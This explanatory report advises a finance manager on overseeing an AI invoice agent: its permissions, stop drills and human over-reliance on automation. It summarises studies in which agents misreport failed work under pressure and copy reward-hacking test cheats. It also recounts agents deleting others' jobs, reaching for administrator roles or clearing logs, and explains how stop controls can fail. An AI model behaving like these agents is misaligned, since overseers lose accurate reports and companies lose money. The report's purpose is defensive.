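A mistaken hold on a £900 payment could leave a self-employed cleaner unable to pay the rent on time. This risk is easy to miss from inside the finance department, where holding a doubtful payment feels safe, and an owner who thinks only of fraud will miss it.

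The owner has to notice when a new use of the agent, such as rating clerks or choosing which contractors to drop, may fall under other laws, though she doesn't have to be a lawyer.

### Plausible errors and misread instructions

People catch absurd errors far more easily than near misses. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants identified which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high when the AI suggested something out of scope as when it suggested a near miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and noticed 29 per cent of planted errors that were two points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. Noticing errors led to little action, as the experts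 revised 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

The finance manager would probably stop an invoice for £1,224,000 from a stationery supplier, because she knows what such orders usually cost. She could easily approve one for £12,420 when the correct amount was £12,240, since both are plausible prices for office chairs. She could catch that error only by checking the invoice against the order form.

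An agent can also carry out an instruction in a way the owner never intended. If she tells it to "deal with urgent invoices first", she means those close to their due date. The agent might instead prioritize any invoice with "URGENT" printed across the top, including fake ones, since fraudsters often use that word.

Asking the agent whether her instruction makes sense may not reveal the problem. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and submit a final version. The more wrong items a person put in the first list, the more wrong items appeared in the assistant's advice. The final ranking tended to be worse when the assistant repeated more of the person's errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and a survival game is very different from accounts payable.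 Even so, if the manager assumes in her question that a matching order number proves delivery, the agent's agreement is poor evidence that it does.

### Reports that hide failure

When the agent reports that it compared sixty invoices with their delivery records, the manager needs to know how far to believe it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested nine models as agents on 1,532 tasks in 28 professional scenarios. Each task had two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. The neutral version contained routine instructions, and the induced version added one of four conditions:

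- **Pressure:** for example, a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline.
- **Incentive:** a reward such as a better ranking.
- **Opportunity:** a gap in the checks, such as a system that confirms only that the attachments are there and trusts the agent about the rest.
- **Conflict:** two demands that pull apart, such as correcting a claim assessment while preserving its original conclusion.

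Xu and colleagues counted a run as deceptive only if the agent had the relevant facts and misrepresented them. An agent that claimed to have downloaded a file after its tool had reported that the file did not exist would count, but one that misread a number would not. A language model judged the runs, and it agreed with a panel of human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

The table gives average deception rates across the nine models.

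| Kind of task | Neutral version | Induced version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change along the way | 31% | 87% |

Finance and organisational management, the field an invoice agent works in, had an induced rate of 72.7 per cent, against 37.2 per cent for software engineering. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because tests can expose a false claim about code, while checking a claim about a financial process may mean piecing together evidence from many steps.

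These rates don't predict how often an agent in an ordinary office will misreport, since the researchers designed the induced tasks to tempt the models. But everyday instructions can contain the same temptations. Incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models on tool-use tasks, and a manager could easily create one by telling the agent that she judges it on the share of invoices matched by five o'clock. Subtle temptations may even produce more deception than blatant ones. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive alone, its deception rate was 58.7 per cent. With all four conditions at once, the rate fell to 19.3 per cent and the model refused far more often.

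A second benchmark, *AgentDecept* (2026), found similar behaviour with different tasks. It placed nine models in 477 situations with added pressure, each with a matched control. Some agents claimed to have completed work after a step had failed, and others left out limitations they knew about. Deception was concentrated in situations where someone in authority had issued a directive or where tools or files were corrupted. The manager's agent would face similar conditions if the delivery database were down and the chief financial officer wanted the batch sent anyway.

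*AgentDecept* found no consistent increase in deception as runs got longer, whereas the long tasks in DecepEval had by far the highest rates. Length may not be the cause, because those tasks also required agents to correct earlier records or decisions. If the corrections explain the higher rates, the manager should worry less about how long the agent has been running than about whether it has had to correct anything.

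DecepEval also shows why she needs to hear about model updates. In the neutral versions of the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1 per cent of runs and GPT 5.6-Sol in 1.5 per cent. An owner who tried both on routine work would have seen little difference between them. With an inducement, their rates rose to 99.6 and 47.8 per cent. The ranking of models also changes with the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much more deceptive than Claude Sonnet 5 when reporting on tools but much less deceptive when coding.

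If the vendor replaces the model, the owner can infer little about the new one from months of good experience with the old one, even if the screen looks the same. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training when systems change. The owner should also rerun a fixed set of difficult invoices through the agent. At least one should have a missing delivery record and a tight deadline, because a model that reports honestly on easy invoices may not do so on that one.

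### Cheating that spreads between agents

An owner whose agent shares records with other agents has a further problem, because agents can copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid forbade the agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

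When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. When they could open a shared record and saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid added a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence only described the checking procedure, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating.

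Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Adding a line to the record to say that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted.

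Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why it made copying so much more likely. The record also shows agents a way to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

The cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but when the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

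These were all programming tasks, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. The choice of model matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so relying on a brand would be unwise.

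Nobody has shown that invoice agents behave this way, but they plausibly could. Suppose one agent can't match an invoice for 120 boxes to an order for 100, so it edits the order to 120 and marks the invoice as matched. The company then pays for all 120. Other agents that read the ledger can now see what the first agent did and that it appears to have been approved. If the manager recovers the overpayment but leaves the entry in place, they can still copy it. She therefore needs to know which records her agents share and what makes an entry count as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For invoices, a test could compare each one with warehouse records that the agents cannot edit.

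### Does training produce able overseers?

The most direct test of a substantial course is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

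Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These are averages over all six cases, so the drop on the three with planted errors was probably larger. The advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

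The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every physician in it had taken the course. The course may have helped, but it still left qualified physicians, working on cases in their own field, vulnerable to errors they had studied how to catch.

Teaching them to distrust the model more would not necessarily have helped. In another trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on those cases they would have done better to defer to it more often. An overseer must be able to tell good output from bad, and general suspicion doesn't help with that.

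In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) showed that a lesson can make people distrust AI advice more without helping them tell which advice is wrong. They randomly assigned students in their last year of school either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, it made students ignore more of the correct ones. An owner trained this way would reject more of an agent's correct work and miss just as many of its errors.

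Specific warnings look more useful than general ones. In an experiment summarised in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, Peters and Scharlau asked people to be sceptical of AI advice about classifying images. This did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), telling people the system's error rate helped them decide when to rely on it. A general warning helped in one experiment, but in another it failed to stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them. It is therefore probably better to teach the manager that "this agent misreads one scanned delivery note in thirty" than that "AI can make mistakes".

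Knowing about AI also doesn't seem to help people judge their own results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. They solved 12.98 on average, compared with 9.45 for a larger group that had worked without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had solved 16.50. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, too small a difference to use in choosing which answers to recheck. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, paying people to assess themselves accurately did not remove the overestimation in a second experiment with 452 people.

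In the first experiment, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their results more. The correlation was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, since someone inclined to overrate their test results may overrate their technical knowledge too. But it is a good reason not to choose an owner because she feels confident about AI, or to judge a course by asking participants to rate their own knowledge. For instance, a role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) raised participants' self-reported AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 points relative to a control group, but this isn't evidence that they would catch a bad payment.

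Training did help pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave them a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts lacked important information.

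After using a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for pupils who had not attended. They also accepted fewer of the poor prompts but were not reliably less willing to accept the good ones, and their final answers were modestly better. The workshop taught pupils to doubt selectively, which the reading exercise had failed to do. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most of Fernandes's participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, a habit the workshop also addresses.

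The result is tentative because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days or would appear in adults who approve payments. Practical advice also does not always work. Koyuturk and colleagues taught some participants specific ways to stop an assistant from echoing their views, such as leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, and gave the others general prompting tips. With the specific advice, the assistant was less likely to repeat wrong items in exactly the same position, but it repeated just as many wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate.

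Better tools can help people who already have training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which one helped. A screen that marks doubtful invoices may therefore be worth buying even for an owner who has done the course.

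### How much technical understanding is enough?

The finance manager needs to understand that the agent can produce a convincing result without having done the check behind it, and that its report may also be wrong. She should know which records and systems it depends on, that its instructions can lead it to misreport, and that a new model may behave differently. She does not need to know how to train a language model or write software, and someone who knows this particular agent could explain what she does need in an afternoon, in plain language and with the company's own invoices. The evidence from Clerc and colleagues suggests devoting much of that afternoon to practice in which the manager judges the agent's output.

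She can get help with deeper technical questions, for example by phoning the vendor to ask why the agent misreads scanned delivery notes. But the vendor cannot tell her whether a pallet arrived on Tuesday, whether £12,420 is a sensible price for those chairs or whether this supplier would really change its bank mid-contract. So an experienced accounts manager with modest technical knowledge will usually make a better owner for this agent than an AI specialist who has never run a payment process.

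Neither kind of knowledge can replace independent evidence, such as the delivery record itself.

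## Setting permissions, the stop control and the owner's authority

The finance manager's knowledge of the agent is most useful before it starts work, while she can still decide what it will be able to do. She has to settle, in this order, what the agent is for, which systems and data it can reach, which actions need approval, what the company records, and how somebody stops it. If the agent is already running when her employer offers her the role, she should settle the same points before she agrees to take responsibility for it.

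### Purpose and limits in writing

An agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. One user told it to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been a colleague's. Another user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). It tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

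"Clear the invoice backlog by Friday" leaves the same kind of gap, because an agent could clear the backlog by paying invoices that a clerk had put on hold for a good reason. A safer statement of purpose might read:

> The agent compares invoices from existing suppliers with orders and delivery records, and queues a payment when all three match. It does not handle refunds, payroll or new suppliers. If a document is missing or two don't match, it stops and asks.

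*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules like the one in the second sentence. It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers is hard to describe that way. A cautious employer could let the agent draft the matches and leave every payment to a clerk. An employer that wants the agent to pay should at least write down who accepted that risk and why.

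### Accounts, data and tools

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Excess access can make damage larger and harder to notice, as in the directorate's hypothetical example of a procurement agent. To save trouble, a company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it first goes into use. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent relies on and can use it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted account.

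The invoice agent needs to read the invoice inbox, the orders, the delivery records and the list of suppliers' bank accounts, and to write to the ledger and the payment queue. It does not need access to payroll or the rest of the company's email, or permission to edit the supplier list. It should also have its own account. If it used the manager's account, it would have all her permissions, and nobody could tell from the log whether she or the agent had approved a payment.

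As far as possible, the company should build these limits into its systems as well as writing them into the agent's instructions. An instruction not to change bank details works only if the agent follows it, and Vaid's agents often cheated on a faulty test despite a clear rule against it. If the agent's account has no permission to edit the supplier list, the agent cannot change the bank details there, even if it ignores the instruction.

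The manager can also extend access in stages, as the directorate advises. For the first month, the agent might only draft matches, which a clerk compares with her own. It could then queue small payments, and the manager could withdraw that permission if the errors were serious.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA's framework, updated in May 2026 with company case studies (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), treats reversibility as one of the main factors in an agent's risk. To sort individual actions, the manager should ask whether the company can undo each one and how far its effects reach. The chance of an error also matters, but she will seldom know it before the agent starts, whereas she can find out in an afternoon whether the bank will recall a transfer.

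Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check. In general, the agent can read and search files without this check, since doing so changes nothing, and edit files in the project folder, since developers can restore an earlier version. Most other actions go to a separate AI model, which can block them. Anthropic instructs this model to block actions such as mass-deleting stored data, sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings.

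The table sorts the invoice agent's actions by the same two questions. The amounts are only examples.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | How far does it reach? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Nothing to undo | No further, unless the agent can also send data out | Runs freely |
| Draft a match | Yes | One draft | Runs freely |
| Queue a payment of up to £1,000 to an account the company has paid before | Until the five o'clock bank run | One supplier, and £10,000 a day in total | Runs freely |
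| Queue any other payment | Until the five o'clock bank run | One supplier, but possibly a large sum | Needs approval |
| Email a supplier | No | Anyone who receives or forwards it | Needs approval |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | Every later payment to that supplier | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or logs | Perhaps not | Every other rule in the table | Forbidden |

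Reversibility alone is a poor guide to setting permissions. For example, a clerk can correct a wrong account number for a supplier in seconds, but every payment made before somebody notices the error goes to the wrong account.

IMDA gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a step that needs human approval. That rule also needs a daily limit. With only a £1,000 limit on each payment, a fraudster whose account was already on the supplier list could send sixty invoices for £950 in one day and collect £57,000. The daily limit in the table would stop the agent after ten of them.

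The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This could save the manager time, but agents that share records may not judge independently, since Vaid's agents readily copied a cheat marked as accepted. She should also avoid requiring her own approval for actions that are easy to undo, because every extra prompt takes her attention away from the payments that matter.

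### What the company records

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises in its guide to human oversight that a system record both the action it proposed and the action finally taken. Suppose the agent proposes paying £12,420 for office chairs and the manager corrects this to £12,240. If the log contains only the final figure, nobody can later tell that the agent made an error or that the manager caught it. For each payment, the log should also identify the documents the agent opened, the version of the model and the person who approved the payment.

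The agent must not be able to edit this log. In another of the directorate's hypothetical cases, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". It does both, because its permissions allow it to. The directorate recommends running agents in an isolated environment where they cannot write to logs, so a separate system would have to record what the invoice agent does.

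### Why stopping is harder than pressing a button

The law requires a stop control only for high-risk systems, but the manager needs one anyway. She might see something wrong and disable the agent partway through a batch of sixty invoices.

When the owner stops the agent, some payments will be half-finished. The agent may have sent an instruction to the bank without recording it in the ledger, so a clerk relying on the ledger could pay the same supplier again. Other payments will already be waiting for the five o'clock bank run. The bank's software sends those, so they will still go out unless she can also hold the queue.

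The agent may have started sub-agents, for instance to ask suppliers for missing delivery notes, and the directorate warns that operators cannot always see them. In Microsoft's system, a company can disable a single agent or a "blueprint", the template it creates agents from. Disabling a blueprint blocks every agent made from it, but a sub-agent made from a different blueprint would keep running.

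An agent's credentials can also keep working after the agent is stopped. An agent typically gets into other systems with an access token, a temporary digital pass. According to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, which covers ordinary applications, a deactivated application gets no new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire. Microsoft's guide to managing agents says that disabling an agent blocks its access and prevents it from getting new tokens, but does not state what happens to existing ones. If the invoice agent also has a separate key to the bank's system, disabling its Microsoft identity would not cancel that key.

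Some systems can cancel a token before it expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can mark an application as compromised, which makes Microsoft's identity service revoke its access. This depends on a feature called continuous access evaluation. The manager would need an administrator to mark the application.

A control may also do less than its name suggests. Administrators can "confirm compromise" of an agent, which raises its risk level to high. Microsoft explains that this blocks the agent only if the owner's company already has a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Without that policy, the control is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

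A company can stop all its agents at once, but Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that other agents may fail and that teams may start building agents under generic application identities, which are harder to spot. The manager therefore needs a way to stop just her own agent. She should disable it before anyone considers deleting it, because disabling leaves all the objects in place for an investigation.

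### A safe state and a drill to test it

For the invoice agent, a safe state could mean that all of the following are true:

- No payment leaves the company unless a person releases it, including payments already in the queue.
- Neither the agent nor any sub-agent can use a token or key to act.
- The ledger agrees with the bank's records, and every invoice in the batch is marked as paid, held or not started.
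- The logs are intact.
- A clerk has a list of urgent payments and can make them by hand.

The last point makes it easier for the manager to stop the agent, because she will hesitate if stopping it means nobody gets paid. AESIA likewise says that a system should have both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan to restore the work it supports.

She can find out whether the company can reach this state by running a drill on a test copy of the system connected to a dummy bank account. The IT team starts a batch of sixty invoices and makes sure the agent has launched at least one sub-agent. The manager's deputy then stops the agent at an unannounced moment, using only the written procedure. A technician tries to make a payment with the agent's existing token every few minutes until the system refuses it. After the bank run's scheduled time, a clerk compares the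 dummy account with the ledger. Finally, the team restarts the agent and checks that it pays nobody twice.

If the old token still works forty minutes after the stop, the manager knows that disabling the agent at 4:40 would not stop it from adding payments to the 5:00 run. She could ask for shorter-lived tokens, or for a hold on the queue that doesn't depend on the agent's credentials. She also knows that the daily limit matters because it caps how much money can leave while the stop takes effect. The company should repeat the drill whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new connection to the bank.

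The deputy's part in the drill is important because the manager will sometimes be on holiday. A stop that only the manager or one technician can operate does not protect the company all year.

### The authority the owner needs

The manager needs the authority to narrow the agent's permissions, stop it without getting approval first, refuse an update and decline the role. Software provides only part of this authority. As a sponsor in Microsoft's system, she would have to ask a technical administrator to remove the agent's access to the payment queue. Her employer could set a standing rule that the administrator narrows the agent's access as soon as she asks, without asking why. Widening access should require her agreement and a second person's, because a mistake there can lose money, whereas narrowing access by mistake usually causes delay.

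If the manager stops the agent over a suspicious account that turns out to be genuine, and her boss criticises her for the late payments, she will wait longer before stopping it next time. The employer should therefore state in writing that she can stop the agent on reasonable suspicion and will not suffer for being wrong.

The rule should also cover who restarts the agent. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on this. One passage allows only technical owners to re-enable an agent, while another lists enabling agents among a sponsor's powers. Either way, it would be sensible to require a second person to agree to the restart, since a manager under pressure from suppliers has a strong reason to decide that the problem is over.

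An update can change the owner's job as well as the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which an AI model decides on many actions that previously triggered a permission prompt. Teams whose administrator had already set a different default were unaffected, and large business customers could choose when to switch. An owner who knew about the change could keep the permission prompts, since users could switch back to them and administrators could turn auto mode off entirely.

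The vendor may give her no way to refuse other updates, such as the withdrawal of an old model. Her authority to refuse then has to include keeping the agent off until it passes her fixed set of difficult invoices.

The authority to decline the role is the easiest to overlook. Only someone who can say no can bargain for a working stop control or two protected hours a week, which gives them a reason to list what is missing. The employer then has to fix it, find a different owner or leave the agent off. If the software entered an employee as sponsor by default, that employee never had this choice, so the company should treat the entry as provisional until they accept in writing.

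### What the register records, and what happens when the owner leaves

An entry in Microsoft's system shows an agent's name, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in history. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent. Up to five of these can be groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. Having so many sponsors can make it unclear who is in charge, and a company that wants one accountable person has to add that rule itself.

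The register may also be incomplete. Microsoft is combining its separate lists of agents into one, which is meant to include agents from other vendors. But some agents made with earlier versions of its tools exist only as ordinary applications, without an agent identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and denying access to any that are unregistered.

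Oversight is weakest when the owner leaves. Microsoft's overview says that sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager, so that someone is always accountable. However, its instructions for administrators list this transfer as a task they can select when setting up a workflow for staff who move or leave. A third Microsoft page says that without these workflows, the transfer still happens, but nobody is alerted and the agent keeps operating with the same permissions.

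Semperis, a security company that sells tools for finding such agents, describes a worse outcome, in which an agent can end up with no sponsor if the employer deletes the sponsor's account. If the employer only disables the account, the agent still appears to have a sponsor, and Microsoft's count of unmanaged agents does not include it. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the result may depend on how an employer has set up its system. An employer can check by making a dummy employee the sponsor of a test agent and then processing that employee's departure.

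Even if the transfer works, it may only put a new name in the register. If the finance manager resigns and the chief financial officer becomes the sponsor overnight, the new sponsor may not know that he is now responsible for the agent, or that it depends on the layout of the delivery records.

In a proper handover, the agent could only draft matches until a new owner had accepted the role. The departing manager would give her the written purpose, the table of permissions, the difficult invoices, the results of the last drill and a list of known faults. The new owner would then run a drill herself.

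The former owner has to explain how the agent works before anyone changes the ownership entry. For shared agents built with tools such as Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2025) says the new owner gains the right to edit and delete the agent, along with any files the previous owner uploaded. The former owner loses all access, including read access, so they can no longer open the agent to explain it.

### How limits loosen

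Permissions can widen over time even if the owner never leaves. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had by June written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes, so in practice these rules were almost as broad. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

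Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The 62 per cent includes people who may have done this only once, so it does not show that most users work without checks. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for auto mode. The users are mostly developers who can choose their own settings, so a finance department with a strict administrator would probably loosen the checks less often. But the figures show that many people loosen limits when they can, and the company's own developers may have that freedom when they maintain the invoice agent.

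A broad permission can look narrow to the person who grants it. Suppose the agent keeps asking a clerk for permission to correct suppliers' postcodes, and an administrator lets it edit supplier records without asking. The interruptions stop, but the agent can now also change bank details, which is prohibited in the manager's table, even though nobody decided to lift that restriction.

An agent can also try to use more access than its task requires without being told to. In an incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the entire cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Without that check, the mistake would have been easy to miss, because a full administrator can also read the bills, and a person who tested only whether the billing pages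 opened would have thought the agent had done the job correctly.

The manager should therefore compare the access an agent has granted or received with the access somebody requested. Her own agent has no reason to grant access to anyone, so its account should not have that power. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, and Claude Code lets an organisation add "hard deny" rules, which the agent cannot override in auto mode even if a user asks it to. If the finance manager's agent had a similar feature, her two forbidden actions would be good candidates for it.

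For the remaining permissions, she could ask an administrator for a list once a month and compare it with the signed table. Expiry dates help if she forgets. Microsoft lets companies grant an agent access for a limited period and notifies the sponsor before it expires. If she does nothing, the access ends and a batch of invoices is late. Expiry dates stop helping if she requests every extension without checking what the agent still needs.

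## Why people over-rely on automated systems

An owner who renews an agent's permissions without checking them usually does so because the agent has caused no trouble for months and checking feels pointless, not out of laziness. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance for decades, at first mostly in aircraft cockpits. They distinguish several ways it goes wrong, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

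| Problem | What happens | An example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: commission error | A person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it | The manager confirms a "matched" payment although the delivery record on her screen is empty |
| Automation bias: omission error | A person misses a problem because the system did not flag it | The agent gives no warning about a new bank account, so she doesn't look at the account number |
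| Complacency | A person watches a reliable system less, usually because other work competes for attention | She glances at the queue between two budget meetings |
| Loss of situation awareness | A person who only monitors no longer understands the current state of things | The agent stops, and she can't work out which suppliers it has paid |
| Low-prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare | She overlooks the first forged invoice in two years |

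### The two forms of automation bias

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

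Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid must have made the students less watchful. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed each mistake.

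These students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Underestimating a system's reliability therefore does not guarantee that people will check it. Students who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

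The aid still improved the overall result, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67, and an employer might be right to buy it on those totals alone. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students would have done almost as well by obeying it every time. They responded correctly to between five and six of its 12 failures, but nearly cancelled out that gain by getting about five of the events wrong that it had handled correctly.

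Radiologists also make commission errors, as the mammogram experiment described earlier showed. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists with a purported AI. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Few hospitals would keep a system with that error rate, so the results don't predict what happens in a clinic. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI, so it is unclear how many of those 12 mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

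Experts may find omission errors harder to avoid. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers in a study led from the University of Nottingham examined a test set of 60 mammography cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Where the tool had wrongly marked a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent without AI. A reader can examine a false mark and reject it, but has no mark to examine when the tool misses a cancer. If the same holds for invoices, the finance manager's greatest risk is in the payments that the agent queues without comment.

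Experience can protect people from over-relying on automated systems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both with and without AI.

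Studies with language models show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the small simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy stayed about the same. The larger trial of AI-trained physicians showed that qualified doctors are susceptible too. Fluent, confident prose might make a language model's mistakes more persuasive than mistakes in a bare score, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly.

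Automation bias is especially hard to notice when the fault lies in a pattern of recommendations and no single one looks wrong. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Over-reliance was probably only part of the reason, since participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some may have lacked fitting intentions as well as epistemic access.

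### Complacency and lost awareness

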